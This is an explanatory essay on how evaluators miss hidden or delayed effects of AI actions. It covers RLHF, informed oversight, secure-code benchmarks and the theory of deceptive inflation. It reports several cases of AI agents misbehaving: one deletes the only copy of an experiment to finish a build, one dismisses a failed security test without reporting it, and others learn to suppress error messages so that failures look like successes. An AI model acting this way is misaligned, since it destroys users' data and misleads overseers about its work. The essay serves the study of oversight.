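# Judging AI actions whose consequences are hidden or delayed

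## How AI actions are scored, and why the moment of scoring matters

Developers shape modern AI systems largely by scoring what the systems do, such as answering a question, changing a piece of software or proposing a plan. A person or an automated grader scores the result, and training then makes the system more likely to produce work like the work that scored well. People make a similar judgement once the system is in use, when they decide whether to accept its work. In both cases the judgement usually comes soon after the work, often before anybody knows how the work will turn out. A plan that looks sound when it is judged can fail months later, and it can harm people the judge never hears from.

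The *agent* is the AI system whose action is being judged. The *evaluator* is the person, team, or other AI system that scores the action. Researchers also call the evaluator a "rater" or "overseer". During training, the score is a number called the *reward*, and training pushes the agent to increase it.

### Learning from a reward

*Reinforcement learning* methods train an agent by reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training language models, gives the example of a thermostat meant to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the agent observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, choices that led to more reward become more likely, and the agent learns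 to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

Delay enters even here. A heater that comes on at 65°F earns nothing at that step, because the room needs time to warm. Reinforcement learning copes by adding up the rewards over a whole run, called an *episode*, and looking for the behaviour with the highest expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

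Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward, $T$ the number of steps in the episode, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. A reward after step $T$ is not counted. So an agent can learn from a delayed effect if the effect occurs and is measured before the episode ends.

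The thermostat's reward is a one-line rule, but most useful work has no such rule. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal can come from. A program can supply the signal for a game of Go, since the rules settle who won. A person can supply it for labelling images or driving well. For tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network, one person cannot take in enough to judge what the agent did. Somebody might still judge economic policy by several years of growth figures, but learning from that feedback is very slow.

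### Learning from people's choices

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is used for tasks where nobody can write down a scoring rule but people can tell better work from worse. In a 2017 paper by Christiano and others, which Lambert treats as the main early reference, people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard three-step recipe for language models in 2022.

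Developers start with a model that has learned from a lot of text to predict what comes next. They then train it on example requests with good answers (about 10,000 in the standard recipe), so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions.

Next, people look at two or more answers to the same request and say which is better. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number. In the most common version, the gap between two answers' numbers fixes the probability that a person would prefer the first:

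$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that people prefer either one is even. If the rewards differ by 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scored answer is about 73%, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Training raises the reward of the answer people chose relative to the one they rejected. Only the gaps between rewards are meaningful, since adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predictions. The reward reflects how people like those who made the comparisons would rank an answer, not how much benefit or harm the answer causes in the world.

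In the last step, the agent answers new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning shifts the agent towards answers that score well. InstructGPT's training used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this step. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and an agent optimised too strongly against it ends up exploiting its mistakes.

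RLHF is now one stage of training among several. For mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether an answer is correct or whether software passes its tests. Coding agents have improved a great deal by learning from runs that a check confirmed as successful, according to *SPROUT* (2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Amazon and Nanjing University. Such runs are scarce on long programming tasks, because one small error can make a run fail even if all the earlier work was good.

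### The moment of scoring

*Judgement time* is the moment when the evaluator gives the score that trains or approves the agent. The thermostat is scored at every step, with continuing feedback from the room's temperature. In standard RLHF, as Lambert points out, an episode consists of one request and one answer, and the answer has no influence on the next request. The episode ends once the reward model has scored the answer, so there is no later step at which a bad effect could lower the reward.

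A coding agent has a longer episode. It reads files, edits them, runs the program and edits again, perhaps hundreds of times. The episode still ends when the final check runs, so it doesn't include anything the software does afterward.

An effect that is unknown at judgement time can therefore reach the reward only as somebody's guess. The guess may be a good one. An experienced reviewer may distrust a certain kind of change because similar ones have failed before, and a reward model that learned from such reviewers may reproduce the distrust. But suppose that two changes look alike to the evaluator, that one will run for years and the other will fail in a month. Both get the same guess and the same reward, so training has no reason to prefer the sound one. (The mathematics of partial observation, where the evaluator sees only some of what happened, makes this exact.)

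RLHF adds a further delay. People make their comparisons first, and the reward model later scores new answers from the agent. No person needs to look at those answers, and the scores are based on what people knew when they made the comparisons. If doctors have since discovered that a popular piece of advice does harm, the reward model will keep giving it high scores until someone collects new comparisons and trains the model again.

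### A change to a payment service

Suppose an online shop has a payment service that sends each card charge to a bank and waits for the reply. Sometimes no reply comes and the customer sees an error. The shop asks a coding agent to fix this, and the agent adds a rule that sends the charge again if the bank has not replied within two seconds. It then runs the tests on its own machine, where a stand-in program for the bank either answers at once or never answers. Every test passes. A human reviewer finds the change short and clear, and approves it.

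That afternoon is judgement time, and nobody has yet seen what the new rule does when the bank is merely slow. When it is, the first charge has already gone through, so the second makes the customer pay twice. This starts to happen at the end of the month, when many people are shopping and the bank takes four seconds to reply.

If the tests and the approval are also used to train the agent, it earns full marks for the rule. A more careful version would attach a unique number to each charge so that the bank could recognise and discard a repeat. That version would pass the same tests, but it would be longer and slightly harder to read, so the reviewer might even mark it down. All of this could happen without the agent meaning harm or having any idea that the problem exists. Whether it suspects a problem is a separate and important question.

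Microsoft had a similar but much larger failure in November 2026, when its online office services went down worldwide for about a day. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) bases its account on the company's preliminary report. In July, engineers had updated the servers that carry Microsoft 365 traffic. The update passed load testing, which sends a system heavy artificial traffic, and then ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months. But it contained a flaw that made parts of the software compete for the same internal lock. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and the load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. In November, extra traffic from the Teams application reached these servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. When a server stopped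 responding, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then hit the same flaw. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, also said the company missed the flaw because the traffic and hardware in its labs did not match what the servers later encountered, according to Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026). The flaw's age slowed the repair because Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes could not quickly reverse one made several months earlier.

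Roda's *When nobody checks the work* notes that nobody has linked the outage to AI, and attributes it to a routine change that existing safeguards failed to detect or contain. The case is therefore not evidence of how often coding agents cause such failures. It shows that a well-equipped evaluator, using a test designed for this kind of danger, can still approve a change whose fault appears only under conditions the test lacked.

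First, AI adds speed. Roda writes that documented incidents over the past year have shown that AI tools may produce or apply changes faster than people can check or fully understand them. The reviewer in the invented shop, for example, may have forty other changes to read that Tuesday. Yadav (2026) made the same complaint about payment systems in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, and called on banks and payment processors to find new ways of verifying that a change is safe.

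### The informed oversight problem

AI also adds an agent that may know more about its own work than the evaluator does. Paul Christiano, who was first author on both the Atari paper and the 2018 paper on training signals, discussed how to score such an agent in a 2016 post and called this the informed oversight problem.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, states the problem more formally. The evaluator wants the agent to do as well as possible by some standard $U$. The agent produces an output $y$, and the evaluator gives it a reward $B(y)$. This works if $B(y)$ is an *efficient* estimate of $U(y)$ relative to the agent, which means, roughly, that the agent cannot predict any error in it. If the agent can predict an error, the output with the highest reward may not be the best one, but training will still favor it. In the payment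 case, an agent that has read in the bank's documentation that replies slow down at the end of the month can predict that the reviewer will score the simple rule too high.

A smarter evaluator may still have this problem. One of Arbital's examples is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves it but submits only part of the grid. The evaluator can solve the puzzle too, but most solutions differ from the agent's, so it cannot tell whether the submitted part belongs to any complete solution. The agent can fix this by submitting the rest of the grid. Another example has no such fix. The evaluator wants pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in them. Finding a message proves that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. Payment code looks closer to the cat pictures, because one double charge proves a change faulty, while passing every test does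 not prove it correct.

Christiano needed an answer because he planned to use amplified evaluators to train systems stronger than any human judge. In this method, a person works with several copies of the current agent, and the team's judgement trains the next version. If the team cannot find out what a single copy knew when it acted, the team's scores will reward work that merely looks good, and a stronger agent will learn from those scores.

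An evaluator who can't see an action's effects has four options. They can wait until the month has ended and score the payment change by the refunds it caused. They can forecast the results and score the change by those, as Christiano advised for effects that lie far ahead. They can simulate a month of trading and show the reviewer the prediction before the real month happens. Or they can limit the damage, for example by sending one payment in a hundred through the new rule and keeping the old code ready, so that a fault found late leads to only a few refunds.

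## The ways a consequence can escape an evaluator

The choice among those options depends on why the evaluator missed the effect. A second reading can catch a faulty line sooner than waiting a month would, but it won't find a failure in a service the reviewer has never heard of.

A *hidden consequence* is an effect of the agent's action that the evaluator cannot observe when judging the action, given the time, tools and access available. The effect may or may not have happened yet. An effect can be hidden in four ways, and the payment change from the last section can illustrate all of them.

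The effect may be *present but unseen*, meaning it already exists in the material in front of the evaluator, who doesn't notice it. The agent's retry rule lacked a unique number for each charge from the start, and the reviewer had the whole change on the screen. More inspection, such as a test against a stand-in bank that takes four seconds to answer, would have revealed the gap.

The consequence may be *outside the evaluator's view*. Suppose the agent tried the rule in a test environment that several teams share, and the repeated requests crashed another team's fraud-checking service. Engineers are already dealing with the crash, but the reviewer has only the payment code and can't learn about the crash from it, however carefully they read. Access to the other team's monitoring would have revealed the problem.

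A *delayed consequence* has not yet happened when the evaluator judges the action. The double charges are an example, since none have occurred by the afternoon of the review. Someone may predict a delayed consequence, but they have to wait to be certain of it. A plan's later costs can also be delayed consequences. If a company cuts its maintenance staff in March, its March accounts won't include next winter's breakdowns.

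Finally, an effect may be *untraced*, meaning the evaluator sees the event but doesn't connect it to the action. Refunds rise at the end of the month, and the finance team notices at once. But the shop also started a sale that week and changed its delivery company, and either could explain the rise.

To find the cause, the shop needs to know what refunds would have been without the new rule. For customer $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the refund if the payment goes through the new rule and $Y_i(0)$ the refund if it goes through the old code. The rule's effect on that customer is the difference between the two, but each payment goes only one way, so one of the numbers is always missing. A causal comparison gets around this by sending customers to the new rule or the old code at random and comparing the averages:

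$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)] \approx \bar{Y}_{\text{new}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{old}}$$

The sale and the delivery company affect both groups alike, so they drop out of the difference.

The same consequence can fall under different cases depending on who is judging and when. The double charges are delayed on the day of the review. At the end of the month they appear in the refund team's records, outside the reviewer's view, and when the refund figures reach the reviewer, the charges are untraced. In Microsoft's November outage, the flaw was present but unseen when engineers tested the update in July, and the outage itself was delayed by more than three months.

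### Hard cases

Some flaws do harm only if someone exploits them. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) describes one in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language for blockchain contracts. When a program rebuilt a list from its own elements, the compiled code recorded the list's new length before copying the data. Safety checks that rely on the length then passed when they should have failed, and a program could write outside the list. The fix copies the data first, but every functional test in the project still passes if someone swaps the two steps back.

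When an agent writes code with a security hole, its action has two consequences. The hole exists as soon as the code does, and close inspection can find it. A theft that exploits it is delayed and may never happen. An evaluator judging the code should look for the hole rather than wait for a theft, because scoring only by thefts would give the same mark to a secure program and to an insecure one that nobody has attacked yet.

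A lost sale is harder to classify because it may leave no record. Suppose an agent's change makes a checkout page hang, and a customer closes it and buys the same shoes elsewhere. The loss is immediate, but an evaluator with access to every file in the company would find nothing about it, because no system records a purchase that somebody decided not to make. The loss is therefore untraced, meaning the shop can see its total sales but not how many more it would have made without the agent's change. The shop can still measure such losses by randomly assigning customers to the old or new checkout and comparing how many buy, but this doesn't identify the customers it lost.

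Then there are harms spread thinly over many people. If a rounding error overcharges a million customers by one cent each, the total is $10,000 and probably nobody complains. Every cent is in the shop's ledger, though, so someone who has the ledger and adds up the column will find it. The worse version has no ledger. Suppose the new checkout makes 2.1% of customers give up where 2.0% would have done so before. By the usual rule of thumb for random trials, the number of customers needed in each group is

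$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the ordinary rate and $\delta$ the change to detect. (The 16 gives an 80% chance of spotting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.) With $p = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.001$, each group needs about 314,000 people. A shop with 50,000 customers a month would have to run the trial for about a year to find a harm that costs it 50 of them every month. A causal comparison is the right method here, but many evaluators could not afford it.

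### Flaws already in the code

Security flaws supply the best evidence on consequences that are present but unseen, because researchers can test the same code twice, once to see whether it works and once to see whether a known attack succeeds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, did this with a benchmark called SusVibes. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software you want to an agent and barely reading what it writes.)

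Zhao and colleagues searched open-source Python projects for features that human programmers had written insecurely and later repaired. They removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that covered only what it should do. This gave them 186 tasks covering 79 kinds of weakness, in projects averaging more than 200,000 lines. They graded the agent's version with functional tests and security tests. They accepted a task only if the original insecure code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. So every task has at least one solution that is open to attack but would satisfy an evaluator who checked only that the feature worked.

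One study tested four models under three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often. Its code worked on 57% of tasks and was both working and secure on 11.8%, so nearly four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw. In one flawed solution, for the web framework Django, the agent wrote a password check that returned immediately if the account had no usable password. The correct version runs a fake check first, so that every reply takes about the same time. Without it, an attacker can time the replies to work out which usernames exist.

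Agents have improved a good deal since then. *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* describes an extended version of the test, with 200 tasks from 108 projects, run by Endor Labs, which sells software security tools. The agent gets a general instruction to follow good security practice but no hint that the task once involved a flaw. Agents can score well by remembering the published repair, so the company removes credit for solutions it confirms as recalled or copied (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). This lowered Claude Opus 5's rate of working and secure code from 46.4% to 32.4%.

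*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Six frontier agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both functional and secure, at 25.1%.

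| Test | Agent | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, December 2025 | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Haynes, September 2026 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Haynes, September 2026 | Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |

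The rows come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between the last two columns is large in every row. In the Endor Labs run, Fable 5.1 wrote 156 patches that passed every functional test, and 89 of them (57%) left the flaw in place.

These percentages don't measure how often everyday agent code is unsafe, because every task comes from a place in the code where programmers had already introduced a known vulnerability. The tests also check for only one known flaw at a time, so code that passes may still have others.

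Veracode, another security vendor, tests models without agent software around them and without asking for secure code. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. The summer round covered 11 new models on 80 tasks, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. The average was 55% in Veracode's first report, so the company concludes that security has stalled.

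That conclusion seems too broad. The Endor Labs figures rose by more than 13 points between April and September, for agents that could read a whole project and were told to take care. Veracode's figures cover bare models whose prompts didn't mention security, and they date from July, before Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out. Both companies also sell products that find security flaws, which gives them a reason to stress the bad news. Still, their results agree with the academic ones that passing functional tests is weak evidence that code is safe.

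More inspection is the obvious remedy, but it costs money. In Fable 5.1's run, nobody knows in advance which 67 of the 156 working patches are secure, so somebody has to read them all. Haynes estimates that this would cost $7,800, assuming half an hour per patch at $100 an hour, compared with $672 for the computing that produced the patches. An AI reviewer would be cheaper. But the gap between the costs of human review and computing will probably grow, because computing gets cheaper with each generation of models and human reading doesn't get faster.

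Inspection also works better on some flaws than on others. Wu and colleagues found that agents avoided memory errors most often, in 34.3% of attempts. These errors can be prevented with a check in the line being written. Agents avoided flaws that expose private information in only 0.7% of attempts. Whether a reply reveals too much depends on who is allowed to see what, which the task description didn't specify. A human reviewer with only the code would have the same trouble, because the flaw is visible there but can't be recognised without knowing those permissions.

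### Damage behind a passing score

An agent can also do harm while reaching an acceptable result. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected records of 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on computer terminal tasks, 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data analysis. The longest ran to 200 steps. Each record contains the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and the computer's output. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. AI judges then sorted the mistakes into types and, in a separate audit, looked for unsafe actions in every run, including runs the benchmark had scored as solved.

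In one run, the agent had to build a software project and got an error that the disk was full. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which freed enough space for the build to succeed, and the run received a passing score. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, none necessary for the task. Most overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. A search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

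Such damage was rare among the solved runs. Between 3 and 14 of them, depending on which of two AI judges counted, contained an irreversible, destructive action, which is at most 0.6% of all the runs in the study. Because that range is wide and benchmark machines contain less worth destroying than a company's servers do, we can't tell from the study how often working agents destroy something valuable. But it shows that a run can pass and still cause a serious loss, and an agent that does thousands of tasks a week could cause one fairly soon.

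The deleted directory also shows how little of a consequence an evaluator may be able to see. A patient reader would find the delete command in the log, but the log may not show that the directory was the only copy. To tell, the evaluator would have to know what else was on the machine and what people used it for. The owner of the experiment, finding an empty disk some weeks later, would have no particular reason to suspect an agent that had been building unrelated software.

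### Seeing a failure without finding its cause

The same records show how hard it is to trace a visible failure back to the step that caused it. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to judge runs and find the first mistake. The judges were better at deciding whether a run had gone wrong, although each leaned towards either false alarms or missed failures. On the terminal tasks, their F1 scores, which combine the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are real, were between 82% and 88%. But the best judge found the exact first mistake in only 32.3% of the failed terminal runs and 26.8% of the failed software repairs.

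Evaluation is difficult partly because one mistake leads to others. In the terminal runs, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. By the end, the log is full of errors, most of which result from earlier mistakes. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

Models can learn this skill, at least in part. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on the human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger judges. When they used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, the success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

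Even a skilled reading of a log can't always establish cause, so evaluators sometimes have to run a comparison. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether flaws already in a project lead agents to write new ones. Nobody can tell from one flawed function whether the agent copied the flaw or would have made the same error anyway, so they prepared 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and unsafe in the other. Across five frontier agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the unsafe version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it dropped from 91% to 42%.

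Only the surrounding code differed, so it must have caused the drop. Every flaw a reviewer lets through can therefore do harm later, because even a flaw that does no harm itself may become the pattern for next month's code. Whoever finds the copy will see a new error in another file, with nothing to connect it to the earlier approval.

### Unforeseeable effects and foreseen ones

All four cases concern what the evaluator can see, but the agent may know no more than the evaluator does. Suppose the bank redesigns its system a year after the payment change and starts to block any shop that sends a charge twice. Nobody could have foreseen this, so the agent hid nothing, and questioning it on the day of the review would not have helped.

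Now suppose instead that the agent knew about the bank's slow replies and submitted the rule anyway because it would pass. The double charges are just as delayed as the blocked payments, but this time the agent knew about the problem when the rule was judged, and the evaluator could in principle have learned of it that afternoon. Only this case involves hidden knowledge as well as a hidden consequence. It is a clear instance of the *foresight gap*, where the agent can predict a consequence of its action better than the evaluator can. Rahman and colleagues respected this distinction when they labelled their runs, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.

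An effect that an agent could have foreseen if it had stopped to think falls between these two. Sun and colleagues showed agents vulnerable code that the agents had just written and asked them to review it for bugs. On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This doesn't prove that they had the flaw in mind while writing, but it does mean that an evaluator could have learned of it in those cases by asking the agent to review its code.

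Wu and colleagues got a similar result by adding one sentence to each task, asking for code that was also secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the other three models they retested gained more than 15 points. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, barely changed. An older agent in Zhao and colleagues' test, which already had a general reminder, improved only from 11.8% to 15.1% when they told it exactly which kind of weakness to avoid. So some agents seem to lack the knowledge to write secure code, while others have much of it but don't use it unprompted.

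Kimi-K3, one of the six agents in Wu and colleagues' test, came closer to knowing about a flaw and not reporting it. Its own tests sometimes found a security problem, but it reasoned that "the test is too strict" and left the code unchanged. An evaluator who ran only the functional tests would have seen working code and no sign that the agent had found the problem.

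## What training rewards when the evaluator sees only part

Kimi-K3 would have scored the same on the functional tests if it had never noticed the security problem in its code. The reward depends on what the evaluator saw and what they believed about the parts they didn't see.

Researchers knew about this problem informally for years. In 2017 OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with people judging its attempts from video. Some approved attempts in which the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video this looked like a grasp. A 2023 review of RLHF's limitations by Casper and others discussed the problem briefly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) worked out mathematically what training rewards in such cases.

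### From the true return to the believed one

Lang and colleagues treat a run as a sequence of states $\vec{s} = (s_0, \dots, s_T)$. A state includes everything that matters about the world at one moment, such as the files on a server or the charges on a customer's card. The *true return* $G$ adds up the rewards that the evaluator would give if they could see every state:

$$G(\vec{s}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

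Under *partial observation*, the evaluator sees only part of a run, such as lines in a log, and has to fill in the rest. Let $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$ be the observations that the run $\vec{s}$ produces. The evaluator uses these to form a belief $B$, which gives each possible run a probability of being the one that happened.

Asked to compare two runs, the evaluator works out the expected return of each under this belief and usually picks the higher one. The probabilities follow the same curve as in ordinary RLHF. Developers fit the reward model as if people had seen everything, so it treats a gap between believed values as a gap between real ones. With enough comparisons, and apart from a constant that doesn't matter, the reward model learns

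$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B\big(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}')$$

$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})$ is the return that the evaluator believes the run $\vec{s}$ earned. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average believed return over the runs it produces, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})]$. The designers wanted the policy with the highest average true return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\vec{s})]$.

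If two runs look identical to the evaluator, they get the same $G_{\text{obs}}$, however different their true returns are. The formula also covers delayed consequences if the sequence of states continues past judgement time and the evaluator gets a blank observation for every later state. The double charges at the end of the month are then part of $\vec{s}$, and $G$ counts them in full, but they can affect the reward only through $B$.

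### A silent installation log

Lang and colleagues explain their result with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The version here is simpler, and its numbers are only illustrative. The installer prints nothing when it succeeds and an error message when it fails. The agent can also add a few characters to the command to discard error messages, so that a failure prints nothing either.

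A clean success is worth 3, a visible error −1, and a hidden error −2. A hidden error is worse than a visible one because the user thinks the software is installed and doesn't know there is anything to fix. When the log shows no error, the evaluator believes with probability 0.6 that the installation worked, so it values that log at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1.

| What happened | Log | True return | Believed return | Overestimate | Underestimate |
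|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | Silent | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Visible error | Error message | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden error | Silent | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Hiding an error gains the agent two points, although a hidden error is the worst of the three outcomes. The agent gains these points even though the evaluator sees a 40% chance that it is hiding an error. That doubt also lowers the score of an agent that did the job properly by two points.

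Suppose the installation works half the time. The ordinary command has an average true return of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1 and an average believed return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The command that discards errors has a true return of 0.5 and a believed return of 1, so training teaches the agent to use it. A more suspicious evaluator would help only if they were much more suspicious. If the evaluator believes a silent log means success with probability $q$, they assign it an expected return of $5q - 2$, which is higher than the return for a visible error whenever $q$ is above 0.2.

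### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The last two columns of the table contain the errors on which the general result depends. The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which the evaluator overrates it, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which they underrate it:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\big), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big)$$

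$\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\overline{E}^-(\pi)$ are a policy's overestimation and underestimation errors, averaged over its runs. Lang and colleagues use them to compare a policy with a reference, normally the policy with the highest true return, and define two kinds of failure. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error and its believed return are both higher than the reference's. It is rated more highly because it looks better than it is. A policy shows *overjustification* if its underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference's. It gives up true return so that the evaluator underrates it less.

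The command that discards errors is a case of deceptive inflation. Compared with the ordinary command, it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the believed return from 0 to 1.

Showing overjustification requires giving the agent a third option, a verbose mode that prints a long report whether or not the installation works. The evaluator then knows exactly what happened but has to read the report, so a successful installation is worth only 2.5.

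| Command | True return | Believed return if $q = 0.6$ | Believed return if $q = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Errors discarded | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Verbose | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the evaluator is trusting, training rewards hiding errors. If the evaluator is more suspicious, training rewards long reports that the evaluator would rather not read. The ordinary command has the highest true return of the three, but it doesn't have the highest believed return for any value of $q$.

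Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these are the only two possible failures. They assume that each state always produces the same observation and that training finds a policy with the highest possible $J_{\text{obs}}$. If that policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't also maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

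The proof is short. For any run, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so it has a larger $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. This difference equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the trained policy must have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. Combined with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lower $J$, each of these changes fits one of the two definitions.

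The same argument applies to any two policies where one looks better to the evaluator but is actually worse, so training doesn't have to reach the optimum. If a few weeks of RLHF make an agent look better but perform worse, the new version shows at least one of the failures relative to the old one.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality and calls $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ the evaluation error. A worse policy can have the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$ only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least as much as its true return falls short. In the installation example, discarding errors lowers true return by 0.5 and raises evaluation error by 1.5.

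### How little it takes

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. Success adds 10 and always prints a message. Failure subtracts 5, plus a penalty $r$ if the agent hid it. An evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA therefore knows that the agent either skipped it or hid a failure. Hiding a failure can still earn a better rating than showing it, because an agent that never tried looks better than one that tried and failed. When the installation is likely enough to work that the agent should try it, training favors hiding failures unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above $5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, that is about 83%.

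If CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But as long as success is possible, it never learns to stop in training, however trusting or suspicious the evaluator is. It learns to try CUDA and hide failures if the evaluator is trusting, and to try it without hiding failures if the evaluator is suspicious, because stopping would then look like a cover-up. At a 10% chance of success, trying without hiding failures has a true value of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping.

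Another of their examples uses NumPy, a Python library whose installer reports only errors. If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent learns to skip the installation and still gets credit for it.

None of this requires the agent to intend anything. In an interview published as *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, a co-author, explained that the team deliberately left the agent's mental processes out of the definition. If the agent discovers by trial and error that discarding error messages earns more approval, training makes this behavior more common, whether or not the agent represents the evaluator's beliefs. Emmons also explained why this doesn't make every misunderstanding deception. A robot might open a refrigerator and lead its owner to believe that it has cleaned the house, but training would favor this only if the false belief earned the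 robot better ratings.

An agent can even learn to hide problems it didn't cause. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, some runs begin in a bad state by chance, and training favours whichever action leaves the evaluator unsure how the run began. A coding agent that inherits a partly broken server could likewise learn to hide the server's condition.

It is less clear whether overjustification is a failure. Emmons compared it to a child who, told to clean the house, keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it. Filan objected that an agent that gives something up to keep people informed may be quite a good thing, particularly for developers who have to design the next agent. The installation example supports him, since the verbose command has a higher true return than the one that hides errors, and the evaluator scores it correctly. In the CUDA example,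 the suspicious evaluator gives up far more for the same reassurance. It seems best to treat overjustification as a sacrifice that can be worthwhile.

### When developers know what the evaluator believes

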